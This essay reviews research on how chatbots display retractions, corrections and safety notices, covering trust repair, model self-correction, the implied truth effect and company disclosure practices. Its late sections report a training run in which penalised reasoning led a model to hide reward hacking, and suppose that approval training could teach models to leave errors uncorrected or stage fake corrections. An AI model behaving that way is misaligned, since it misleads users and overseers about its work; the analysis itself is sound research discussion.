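Denying fault was best at preserving existing trust but did not restore lost trust. The most effective message for restoring trust was a long explanation, which also described how staff were fixing the problem, but a successful delivery was about twice as effective. These estimates come from only 16 people, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

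The success of denials conflicts with Pareek and colleagues' finding that a denial did worse than no message. Participants in the hospital couldn't see what had happened, so they could believe that nobody had been there to receive the medicine, whereas Pareek and colleagues' participants could recognise mislabelled pictures of familiar things. The parent is more like the hospital participants and might accept a false excuse about where the wrong dose came from. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that hide a robot's fault.

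### When errors and messages repeat

A message that repairs trust after one error may not be enough after several. In an experiment described in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes and apologised, denied fault, explained or promised to do better. None of these messages fully restored its trustworthiness. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) adds that the robot still seemed less able and honest than before its mistakes, and that denials worked worst.

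*WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment as showing that apologies, explanations and promises stop working as errors accumulate. The result doesn't establish that, because the experimenters measured trustworthiness only once, after the third mistake. The messages may have become less effective with each mistake, or they may have worked equally well every time without ever fully making up for the error.

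The hospital figures show how trust could decline in the second case. If a denial preserves high trust 88% of the time, the chance that high trust survives three failures in a row is 0.88³, or about 68%. For an apology with a promise, the chance is 0.67³, or about 30%. Both calculations assume the message works as well the third time as the first.

In a larger experiment, Esterwood and Robert (2023, *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*) measured trust before and after every mistake. They had 400 people check the boxes a robot picked in a simulated warehouse. In most groups, the robot picked the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth tries. It then gave the same apology, denial or promise each time, or stayed silent. They found no significant change in the messages' relative effectiveness from the first mistake to the third. Apologies and denials worked better for people who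 thought the robot could have feelings, and for them the messages remained effective after repeated mistakes.

This is evidence against a general rule that messages lose their effect with repetition, but it is of little help to chatbot providers. In *Who's Sorry Now*, about two-thirds of participants' comments on whether chatbots have minds described them as lacking human qualities such as emotions. A provider could make a chatbot seem more capable of feeling, but Esterwood and Robert warn that this may be deceptive and could lead people to trust a machine that can't do the job.

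Other results also suggest that messages only partly repair trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's apology with a sad face recovered 44% of the trust lost in one construction-style task and 38% in another. People's willingness to reassign work fell after as few as two errors. Webb and colleagues point out that trust may not have time to recover between errors in quick succession.

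Promises carry an extra risk because another error breaks them. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023) studied repeated failures by a robot whose words didn't match its behaviour. Trust fell significantly when the robot broke a promise, compared with when it gave a general apology.

These findings suggest that a fixed message shown at every retraction can help only so much. Because the message has to fit every case, it can't give the specific cause of any one. It is also the same whether the deletion was justified or mistaken, so it can't help users tell which. Nahar and colleagues found that giving a reason did less for satisfaction when refusals were more frequent, and a fixed message may likewise help less as users see it more often.

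If a user asks 20 questions a day and an output check deletes one answer in 50, the user would see the notice every two and a half days on average. If the notice included a promise such as "We're working to stop this happening", the next deletion would seem to break it within days. But the user would receive 49 ordinary answers between deletions, while the warehouse robot picked only two correct boxes between mistakes, so trust in the chatbot would have much more opportunity to recover.

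Changing the message from one error to the next might help, but there is little evidence either way. Esterwood noted in 2023 that most studies of repeated errors had used the same kind of message each time, and knew of none that had varied the order. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the lost trust comes from repeating the message rather than from the errors themselves.

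## Do users learn which answers to rely on?

When a chatbot shows the same notice every time it deletes an answer, users have to work out what the retraction means. They could take it as evidence about the retracted answer, the remaining answers, or the chatbot as a whole. The right conclusion depends on how many wrong answers the system catches and how many right ones it withdraws by mistake.

### What a retraction should teach

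Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 (20%) are wrong. One version of the system retracts half of the wrong answers, and another retracts only 5% of them. Both also retract 2% of the right answers. (All these figures are invented.)

| Step | Catches 50% of errors | Catches 5% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers retracted | 200 × 0.50 = 100 | 200 × 0.05 = 10 |
| Right answers retracted | 800 × 0.02 = 16 | 800 × 0.02 = 16 |
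| Share of retracted answers that were wrong | 100 ÷ 116 = 86% | 10 ÷ 26 = 38% |
| Right answers left standing | 800 − 16 = 784 | 800 − 16 = 784 |
| Wrong answers left standing | 200 − 100 = 100 | 200 − 10 = 190 |
| Share of standing answers that are right | 784 ÷ 884 = 89% | 784 ÷ 974 = 80% |

With the first version, users should distrust a retracted answer and trust the others somewhat more. If they accepted every answer that wasn't retracted, their false trust, as Palod and colleagues define it, would be 11% instead of 20%. With the second version, most retracted answers were right, and the remaining answers are hardly more reliable than if the system had retracted nothing. A retracted answer is still almost twice as likely to be wrong as an average one (38% against 20%), so users should check it but not assume it is false.

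Most retractions are justified only if this condition holds:

share of wrong answers retracted ÷ share of right answers retracted > right answers ÷ wrong answers

The right-hand side is 800 ÷ 200 = 4. The first version passes (50 ÷ 2 = 25) and the second fails (5 ÷ 2 = 2.5). If only 5% of answers were wrong, the right-hand side would be 19, so a more accurate chatbot needs a more precise check to keep most of its retractions justified.

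Users don't know any of these rates. They can only notice how often the chatbot retracts an answer, which is a poor guide to how reliable its other answers are. The second version retracts 26 answers in every 1,000. A chatbot that was wrong only 2% of the time, caught half of its errors and made false retractions at the same rate would retract about 30. Users would see a similar number of retractions from each, but the more accurate chatbot's remaining answers would be right 99% of the time instead of 80%. Someone who counted every retraction against the chatbot would also prefer the version that catches 5% of its errors to the one that catches half, because it retracts 26 answers instead of 116.

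### How often models take back their own errors

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) measured how often three small models retract wrong answers without a prompt from the user. Yang and Jia chose questions that tend to produce errors, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where Clinton was born. A model that named another city had the information it needed to spot its mistake. They kept only wrong answers of this kind and right answers that the model could confirm. They then put each answer at the start of the model's response, let the model continue writing, and had a larger model judge whether the continuation retracted the answer.

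| Model | Type of question | Wrong answers retracted | Retractions that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Birthplace and profession | 25.8% | 90.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Children of named parents | 14.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | Birthplace and profession | 11.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | Children of named parents | 2.9% | 96.7% |
| Olmo 2 (7B) | Birthplace and profession | 13.2% | 98.8% |
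| Olmo 2 (7B) | Children of named parents | 1.5% | 88.2% |

The models usually left their errors standing, but most of their retractions were justified. The last column overstates how reliable those retractions are, though, because about half of the answers in the test were wrong. On the birthplace questions, Llama retracted 26% of its wrong answers and, by implication, about 3% of its right ones. In the 1,000-answer example, that would mean 52 justified retractions and 23 false ones, so about 70% of retractions would be justified, and 84% of the answers left standing would be right. Llama would probably retract a smaller share of the errors that it couldn't recognise even when asked.

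Yang and Jia investigated why models don't retract some errors that they can identify in a separate conversation. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell right answers from wrong ones on other sets of questions. They call its output the model's "belief" about an answer at the moment of writing. On the test questions, the probe predicted whether the model would retract an answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. When a model didn't retract an error, its internal activity usually resembled that for a right answer.

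The researchers then changed this internal activity directly and found that it helps cause retractions. Shifting it towards the pattern for wrong answers made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, including correct ones, while shifting it the other way almost eliminated retractions.

Llama also missed chances to retract because it stopped writing. On the birthplace questions, it ended its response right after the name 74% of the time. When the researchers added the word "is" to force it to continue, the share of wrong answers it retracted rose from 26% to 57%. The same change made almost no difference on the questions about children. A chatbot that gives short answers may therefore have fewer chances to correct itself.

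Training can make retraction much more common, but the model may also retract right answers. After Yang and Jia trained Llama to confirm right answers and reject wrong ones, it retracted 85% of its wrong answers on the birthplace questions, but also about 24% of its right ones. In the 1,000-answer example, it would make 169 justified retractions and 189 false ones. Of the answers left standing, 95% would be right, but so would more than half of the retracted ones.

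Yang and Jia left out reasoning models. Cheng and colleagues and *First Try Matters* (2025) both found that when these models recheck an answer, they mostly confirm it. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), checking after an answer corrected only five of DeepSeek-R1's failed answers, and all five changes concerned formatting. But in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), every tested model corrected some of the errors researchers had planted in its reasoning.

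Models correct more errors when a system tells them to look again. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested two such methods on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One fixed 47.1% of wrong answers and spoiled 4.5% of right ones, while the other fixed 40.8% and spoiled 7.5%. In the 1,000-answer example, the first would fix 94 answers and spoil 36, so a user who saw a rewrite would have good reason to prefer the new answer. The second would fix 82 and spoil 60, which is not far from a coin toss. (These counts leave out changes from one wrong answer to another.)

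The amount of damage also depends on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that models reviewing their own answers turned right answers wrong at a rate of at most 2.1% on a benchmark with easily checked solutions, but up to 13.25% on two others. A chatbot that gives way whenever a user objects could do worse. A provider also cannot assume that a model's rate will last, because *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that models' disclosure of their failures is unstable under reinforcement learning, a common training method.

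### Learning from an adviser's record

Users who can't see these rates might still learn from experience. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. The first four conversations established the adviser's track record, and the fifth tested whether participants would follow its advice. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others never did.

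In the third experiment, the researchers assigned 420 students at random to these conditions. The last question was one that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Among the students who had full conversations, these shares switched to the adviser's answer:

| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
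|---|---|---|
| Learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students followed the adviser with the good record much more often than the one with the poor record. They had judged the adviser's record correctly, but in this case that led them to abandon a right answer. Without feedback, students followed the inaccurate adviser 10 points more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

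The first two experiments ended with a question that participants were unsure about. With feedback, 95% followed the adviser that had always been right and 61% followed the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. The parent who asks about a painkiller is also unsure and seldom finds out whether the chatbot was right.

People sometimes resisted a false answer without becoming warier of the adviser. In the early conversations without feedback, which covered questions they felt sure about, they accepted false answers less often than true ones. But by the last conversation, they followed the inaccurate adviser as readily as other people followed the accurate one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may need an outside authority to confirm an error before they trust the adviser less.

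### Whether a retraction can serve as feedback

A retraction is a signal that an answer was wrong, but it comes from the system users are trying to judge. Jones and colleagues tested only two conditions, authoritative feedback and no feedback, and they recommend research on the less reliable signals that people get in ordinary life.

The feedback in their experiments covered every answer and was always correct. By contrast, a chatbot that catches half of its errors alerts users to about 100 of the 200 in the example and gives 16 false alarms. One that catches 5% alerts them to about 10 and gives the same 16 false alarms, so most of its alerts would mislead users.

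The missed errors aren't random either. If a model retracts an answer only when its internal activity indicates that the answer is wrong, as Yang and Jia's results suggest, then the fault that caused an error can also keep the model from retracting it. Users would learn about the kinds of errors the model recognises best, but not the kinds it tends to miss. A separate fact check against other sources could catch some of the missed errors and would be closer to outside feedback.

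The advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiments sometimes gave up the position they were told to defend, which is the closest these experiments come to a retraction. The language models did so in 119 conversations, about 4% of the total, and in all but one the abandoned position was false. When the adviser and the participant had disagreed at the start, the participant ended up with the adviser's assigned answer 8% of the time if the adviser conceded and 71% if it didn't.

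People therefore seem to take an adviser's concession seriously, at least as a reason to reject that answer. But some of the difference may arise because participants who argued well were both more likely to prompt a concession and harder to persuade. The concessions were also unusually reliable because the models were arguing for answers they wouldn't normally have given. Nearly half of the concessions concerned a single puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The researchers didn't assign concessions at random, so the experiments can't establish whether a concession changes how much people trust the adviser's next answer.

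Outside feedback can quickly override a system's own signals. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with a confidence rating or information about sources. These indicators slightly affected how accurate and trustworthy people found the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. If retractions work the same way, they will matter most to users who never learn from another source whether an answer was right, and those users are the least able to notice a false retraction.

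### When silence looks like approval

A system's signals can also lead people to check less. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees thought high confidence meant that the AI had already verified its answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Users who have seen a chatbot correct some answers could likewise conclude that it has verified the ones it left alone, as the second view predicts.

Psychologists have found this pattern in people's reactions to news and call it the implied truth effect. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the perceived accuracy of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. But the perceived accuracy of false headlines without the tag rose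 to 0.229, and that of true headlines rose from 0.530 to 0.542. These increases were statistically significant but small, about a third as large as the tag's effect on the headlines that carried it. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified the headline.

A second experiment used a red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines and asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing each story:

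| Headline | Would share when no headlines had stamps | Would share when some false headlines had stamps |
|---|---|---|
| False, with a stamp | 29.8% | 16.1% |
| False, without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% |

Pennycook and colleagues show mathematically that a rational reader can make this inference. A headline without a warning may be unchecked, or it may have been checked and found true, and the second possibility should raise the reader's confidence. In the second experiment, 16 of the 20 headlines without stamps were true (80%), compared with half of all the headlines. People had good reason to trust the unstamped headlines more as a group, even though this made the four false ones more persuasive.

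By the same reasoning, the answers a chatbot leaves unchanged deserve more trust if it catches half of its errors, but almost no more if it catches 5%. Participants in the second experiment knew that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. Chatbot users don't normally have such a figure, so they could trust unchanged answers too much when the chatbot catches few of its errors.

The implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly when the researchers also stamped three-quarters of the true headlines "TRUE", so that a missing stamp meant only that nobody had checked the headline.

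Headlines in a news feed come from many publishers, so a warning on one is little evidence about the others. But the same model writes all of a chatbot's answers, and a retraction is evidence that it makes mistakes. Visible revision could therefore lower trust in the answers it leaves unchanged instead of raising it. Even with news, general warnings about misinformation made true stories seem less accurate too, in research described in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021).

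The tests closest to AI answers offer some evidence but don't settle the question. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) examined labels on AI-generated images. The labels made people more likely to believe misleading claims shown with ordinary, unlabelled images, which the researchers suggest the implied truth effect may partly explain. The labels also made people less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, so they didn't reliably make people's beliefs more accurate.

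*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared four ways of handling text that a system had rated as less factual: highlighting the doubtful parts, highlighting the more factual parts, removing the doubtful parts, or making them vaguer. The 148 participants trusted the answers more when the doubtful parts were removed or made vaguer than with either kind of highlighting, and thought the answers were just as good. This fits the idea that people trust text more when they see no sign of a problem. However, the system in this study hid the doubtful text, whereas readers of a streamed answer may see text before it is removed.

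In another experiment, *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) found that people preferred and trusted a design that coloured every phrase according to how factual it was, and that they found the answer easier to check than when the text had no colours. Like the "TRUE" stamps, this design leaves nothing unmarked. Higher trust is an improvement only if the colours are accurate. Warren and colleagues also describe earlier research in which highlighting uncertain text reduced over-reliance but made people reject more of the AI's correct answers.

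### When trust falls but behaviour stays the same

Users who become warier may not act on their doubts. The *PaperTrail* experiment tested an interface that breaks a chatbot's answer into claims and matches them to claims in research papers. Users can see which claims have support and which relevant findings the answer leaves out. Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers each edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about Mars missions. They used PaperTrail for one draft and, for the other, an ordinary interface that linked sentences to their sources.

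Average trust in the language model was 3.68 out of 7 after using PaperTrail and 4.22 after using the ordinary interface, a statistically significant difference. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft people kept:

reliance = 1 − number of word edits ÷ number of words in the longer version

Someone who left the draft alone would score 1, and someone who replaced 50 words in a draft of 200, not counting common words such as "the", would score 1 − 50 ÷ 200 = 0.75. Average reliance was slightly higher with PaperTrail (0.75) than with the ordinary interface (0.73), even though trust was lower with PaperTrail. The difference in reliance was not significant.

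The researchers offer several explanations. Learning a new interface may have taken time and attention away from editing, and participants rated PaperTrail as harder to use. PaperTrail's openness may have made the whole system seem dependable even as people lost trust in the model. Or it may have made some people more trusting and others less, so that neither change showed in the average. With only 26 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest change in behaviour.

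The measure counts edits rather than mistakes. A participant who checked every claim and found the draft sound would leave it alone and score 1, the same as someone who never read it. The result therefore doesn't show that people kept text they should have changed.

Jones and colleagues' first experiment gives clearer evidence of a gap between trust and reliance because the adviser's record was known to be bad. Participants who had received feedback rated the adviser that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still followed it on the last question. On average, they were only 21% confident in their own answers to those final questions, so many had little other basis for an answer.

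## How to design safety interventions that users can see

People may follow advice they distrust if they have no other advice, so a safety intervention has to either keep the wrong answer off the screen or give the user something to use instead.

### Four displays and two kinds of text

Suppose a check catches the two-hour interval in the painkiller answer. The application could hold the answer back until the check finishes, or delete the sentence and leave a notice. It could also strike through "two hours" and write "six hours" beside it, or keep the sentence and append a correction.

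Suppose a different user asks how to make a poisonous gas, and the chatbot starts to list the steps. The steps are dangerous because they are accurate, so the chatbot has no errors to correct.

| Display | What the parent learns | Harm left by the wrong dose | Harm left by the dangerous steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back until checked | Nothing about the error | Only errors that the check misses | Only steps that the check misses |
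| Delete with a notice | That something was wrong, but not the right dose | The parent may remember "two hours" | The user keeps whatever they read or copied |
| Strike through and correct | Which figure was wrong and what replaces it | The parent may misread or copy the old figure | Every step stays legible |
| Append a correction | The same, if they read far enough | The parent may stop before the correction | Every step stays legible |

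Holding text back is the only option that protects users from both kinds of text, because a retracted claim can keep influencing people who have seen it. However, users then see no sign of the error. Do and Geyer's participants trusted answers more when the system had removed the doubtful parts without showing them, so the parent may overestimate how reliable the chatbot is on its own.

Deletion is a poor way to correct the wrong dose. If the system did delete it, the notice would need to tell the parent where else to look, for example "We removed a dose that may be unsafe. Do not use it. Check the leaflet in the packet." Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that giving a reason would also reduce the annoyance, although they tested refusals that came before any text appeared.

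Deleting dangerous text after it appears is also unreliable. In *Content may violate usage*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT user complains that answers to ordinary requests, such as an email about a survey deadline, appear and then vanish. The user often takes quick screenshots to keep them. Someone who wanted the steps for making the gas could do the same.

When a wrong dose has already appeared, the best choice is probably to strike it through and show the right figure beside it. Wong and colleagues found that a correction worked better when it reminded readers of the false claim, and the struck-through text provides that reminder. But if the parent pastes the answer into a text message, the line through "two hours" may disappear, leaving two figures with nothing to show which is right. Adding the word "wrong" next to the old figure could prevent this.

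The closest evidence on appended corrections is Sen and Lee's experiment with Drew, where the correction reduced belief in the false claim. But Drew's users could not skip the correction, while a parent looking up a dose may stop reading after finding a number. An appended correction works better if it comes immediately after the error and begins with the right dose.

*The Streaming Rollback Problem*, another post on tianpan.co, recommends removing the offending passage and showing the user that it was removed. The post calls this more honest than silently ending the stream, but not a fix, since the user may already have acted on what they read. This is an engineer's advice and has not been tested on users.

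An application could also mark text as provisional before anyone reads it. Microsoft's Asynchronous Filter reports how much of an answer it has fully checked, so a developer could show the rest in grey. One reason to try this is that Hey and colleagues found that a source's credibility matters more when people know it in advance. But the filter looks for things like hate, violence and copyrighted text. A parent who saw "every two hours" turn from grey to black might think someone had verified the dose.

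### A simple rule for when to hold text back

The choice between holding text back and showing it first depends on how the cost of waiting compares with the cost of occasional deletions. The following rule is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Holding back is better when:

cost of delay per segment < p·c·(h + t) + (1 − p)·f·t

- *p* is the chance that a segment of text contains a fault.
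- *c* is the share of faults that the check catches.
- *h* is the harm from faulty text that the user sees before its deletion.
- *t* is the cost in lost trust when the user sees a deletion.
- *f* is the share of good segments that the check deletes by mistake.

The right-hand side is the average harm from showing a segment first. If the check catches a fault, the user has already seen the text and then sees it disappear, so the harm is *h* + *t*. If the check deletes a good segment, the harm is *t*. Faults the check misses do the same harm under both designs, so they cancel out.

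With *p* = 0.01, *c* = 0.9, *h* = 50, *t* = 5 and *f* = 0.01, the threshold is:

0.01 × 0.9 × 55 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.495 + 0.0495 = about 0.54

Suppose we measure harm to the user in units equal to the annoyance of a ten-second wait, and annoyance grows in proportion to the wait. Holding back a segment is then worthwhile if it delays the segment by less than about 5.4 seconds, or 0.54 units. In NVIDIA's test, checking the complete answer first added about 3.1 seconds to the average wait for the first words. If we treat the whole answer as one segment, that delay is about 0.31 units, which is below the limit, so the application should hold the answer back.

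The threshold changes as follows when *h* and *f* vary:

| Harm from text seen (*h*) | *f* = 0.001 | *f* = 0.01 | *f* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 4.55 | 4.59 | 4.79 |

Harm, *h*, matters most in deciding whether a delay is worthwhile. For a clumsy joke, *h* might be 5, and a delay of 3.1 seconds is then worth accepting only if the check makes many false retractions. When *h* is 500, a delay of 45 seconds would be worthwhile. An *h* of 50 equals about eight minutes of waiting, so that value suits an embarrassing mistake better than an overdose.

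Trust makes little difference to the threshold when the text is dangerous. If *t* were zero, the threshold would fall only from 4.59 to 4.50 for *h* = 500, but from 0.14 to 0.045 for *h* = 5. A provider can therefore decide to hold back instructions for making a poison without knowing how users react to deletions. It needs that information for everyday answers, where delays and deletions matter mainly because they annoy users and affect their trust.

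The rule treats every loss of trust as harmful, but a parent who becomes warier of a chatbot's dosing advice after seeing a wrong dose may be better off. It also leaves out the value of the good text that a false alarm removes, because the user loses that text under both designs. As a result, the rule favors holding text back when a check raises many false alarms, even though improving the check would be better. A refusal after a wait can also damage trust, so *t* should include only the extra damage from a visible deletion.

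In practice, *c* and *f* also depend on the design, since a check that sees the complete answer can judge it better than one that sees a fragment. The rule also doesn't account for who bears the harm. A user who asks about poisonous gas gets a faster answer, but the danger is to other people. Microsoft also warns that its Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against copyright claims, may not cover protected material that the filter flags after it has appeared.

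Finally, the rule compares holding text back only with deleting it. A strike-through that gives the parent the right dose should leave less harm than a deletion. That would lower *h* and make showing text first easier to justify. In the gas example, a strike-through would prevent no harm.

### What companies show their users

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their current notices in help articles, including OpenAI's *Why Was My ChatGPT Prompt Blocked?* and Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. OpenAI also explains the warnings that appear in Playground, a tool for trying out its models.

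| Event | What the user sees | Explanation in the help article |
|---|---|---|
| Claude switches to another model | A notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered | An automated check flagged something the model had read |
| Claude's content filter blocks an answer | "Output blocked by content filtering policy" | The filter usually aims to stop Claude reproducing existing material |
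| ChatGPT runs an extra check on biology or cybersecurity | A longer wait, then either the answer or no answer | The notice alone doesn't mean that the user broke a rule |
| ChatGPT blocks a prompt | A message that it has blocked the prompt | The prompt may have broken a policy or threatened security |
| Playground flags an answer | A moderation warning | The system may have flagged safe text by mistake |

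The wording of a notice can suggest a different reason for a block than the company's explanation does. A user who sees "content filtering policy" could easily think that Anthropic found the text offensive, but Anthropic says these blocks don't reflect a judgement about whether the content is proper. The forum user with the survey email saw a message that the request might violate policy. For users in that position, the most useful part of OpenAI's article on extra checks is the assurance that a notice is not a finding against them. The notice itself should include that assurance.

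A message that blames the user's request for a block may also be wrong. Anthropic's checks examine everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so something the user never typed can cause a block. "A safety check flagged material in this conversation" would be more accurate than "your request may violate our policy".

OpenAI accepts some false alarms in Playground, saying it's better "to catch too much than miss a genuinely unsafe response". This is reasonable when a missed unsafe response could do great harm, but users will also see safe text flagged. They can report a mistake by clicking a thumbs-down icon beside the warning, which is easier than looking for a support page after the answer has gone.

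These notices mostly explain limits on what the system will provide. None of them concerns a wrong dose in an otherwise harmless answer, and a user can't tell from them whether the facts in the remaining answer are right.

### Interventions that users discover later

A provider can avoid a visible interruption by sending a request to a more cautious model without telling the user. OpenAI did something similar in 2025, when it began routing sensitive parts of ChatGPT conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to models it considered better suited to them. According to The Decoder, the switch applied to single messages and was obvious only if users asked the model about it. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes the anger of many paying users when they found out.

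Asking the model is also a poor way to find out whether a switch happened. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it works. A chatbot's answer could wrongly state that no switch happened or give a made-up reason for one. A label that the application adds from its own records avoids this problem.

Anthropic faced a similar backlash in June 2026 after disclosing in the safety document for its new model, Claude Fable 5, that the system would silently downgrade some requests about advanced AI development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Within days, Anthropic apologised and promised to show users every switch to its less capable model, Opus 4.8, but it kept the restrictions.

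Making a safeguard visible has a drawback, as Anthropic's defence of the hidden version shows. People can probe a safeguard they can see by sending variations of a request until one gets through. In a statement quoted in The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026), the company said hidden safeguards could be narrower and produce very few false positives, while visible ones would have to cover more and so flag more harmless requests until the company improved them. Making an intervention visible could therefore raise *f* in the cost rule.

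Anthropic was already showing users its switches on biology questions when it cut those blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The change suggests that many of the earlier blocks had interrupted users unnecessarily, although the company also had to decide how much risk to accept.

The complaints don't measure how many people trusted either company less, and the loudest critics of Fable 5 were AI researchers, whose own work was affected. But both cases show that hiding an intervention can delay a loss of trust and give people a second complaint, about the concealment. Preventing misuse is no excuse for hiding a corrected dose, because nobody can misuse the knowledge that the chatbot got a dosing interval wrong.

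### Saying who made the change

If a separate check changes the dose, the notice should say so. Otherwise, the parent may rely on the same model in an app without that check. The notice could read, "An automatic check corrected this dose. The AI that wrote the answer did not catch the error."

Providers have a reason to make the model appear to correct itself, with a message such as "Sorry, I made a mistake. It should be six hours." Drew gained so much from correcting itself that this message may earn the product more trust than an honest notice would. The model hasn't earned that extra trust, but a provider that measured success by trust ratings would choose the misleading version.

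Anthropic's label is close to a good way of telling users that the model has changed. But after a switch, the conversation stays with the less capable model until the user changes it back. Someone who missed the notice and doesn't read the labels could judge Fable 5 by answers that came from Opus.

How much detail a notice should give depends on what was changed. If the answer gave a wrong dose, the notice can give the old figure, the new figure and the source of the correction. If the answer explained how to make a dangerous gas, the notice should identify the check and the general subject, but not the words that triggered the check, because those would help someone rephrase the request to get past it. Neither notice should claim that the check has verified the rest of the answer.

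### Keeping a record

A notice that disappears with the conversation is no use to a parent who opens the medicine cabinet again next month. A short record could stay with the answer:

*14:02. Interval changed from "every two hours" to "every six hours". Made by: automatic fact check. Source: patient leaflet.*

The record would help a parent who read the answer before the change, and another who came to the conversation later. It would also help users challenge false retractions. OpenAI asks users whose harmless requests are repeatedly blocked to send the exact message, the model, the date, time and time zone, and the request ID if there is one. Few people note these details when an answer disappears, but the application already has most of them and could attach them to a report automatically.

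For dangerous text, the record should show that text was deleted without restoring it. A provider could keep a private copy to review disputed cases, but it would then be storing sensitive conversations, and some organisations forbid it to retain their data. For those organisations, the record might have to be limited to the time of the deletion, the check that triggered it and the content category.

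No single user can tell how reliable a check is, but reviewers could estimate it from many users' records. They could take a random sample of retractions and publish the share that were justified for each kind of check. They would also need to sample answers that the check left alone, since otherwise a check that missed almost every error could still look excellent. A notice could then include the result, such as "This check catches about half of wrong doses." That would give a parent some protection against assuming that every dose without a correction is right.

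### What training on approval could teach

A company may train its models on signs of user approval, such as thumbs-up ratings. If users mark down answers with corrections, a model can earn better ratings either by making fewer mistakes or by leaving its mistakes uncorrected. The second is often easier, and a parent who never learns that an answer gave the wrong medicine dose has no reason to rate it badly.

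*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a comparable effect that Google saw in a small training run. The run penalized the model for reward hacking, which here meant taking shortcuts to get a high score without doing the task as intended. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that during training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the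 fall.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would become 126 by the end. Undisclosed hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, and disclosed hacks would fall from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged progress by the model's disclosures would have seen a large improvement even though hacking had increased.

This is only an analogy for visible corrections. The run used a penalty on reasoning, not user ratings, and was not part of any production model. Users may also reward corrections rather than punish them, as the reactions to Drew suggest. Training on approval could then teach a model to stage corrections, for example by making a trivial mistake and fixing it. Zhou and Hu's participants saw intelligence in random edits, so users might not be able to tell staged corrections from real ones.

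Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A chatbot provider could take a similar precaution by keeping ratings of corrected answers out of the model's training and using them instead to improve the check and the wording of its notices. The provider could test whether the model still discloses its mistakes by asking it questions with known answers and counting the errors it corrects, the errors it leaves standing, and the right answers it withdraws.
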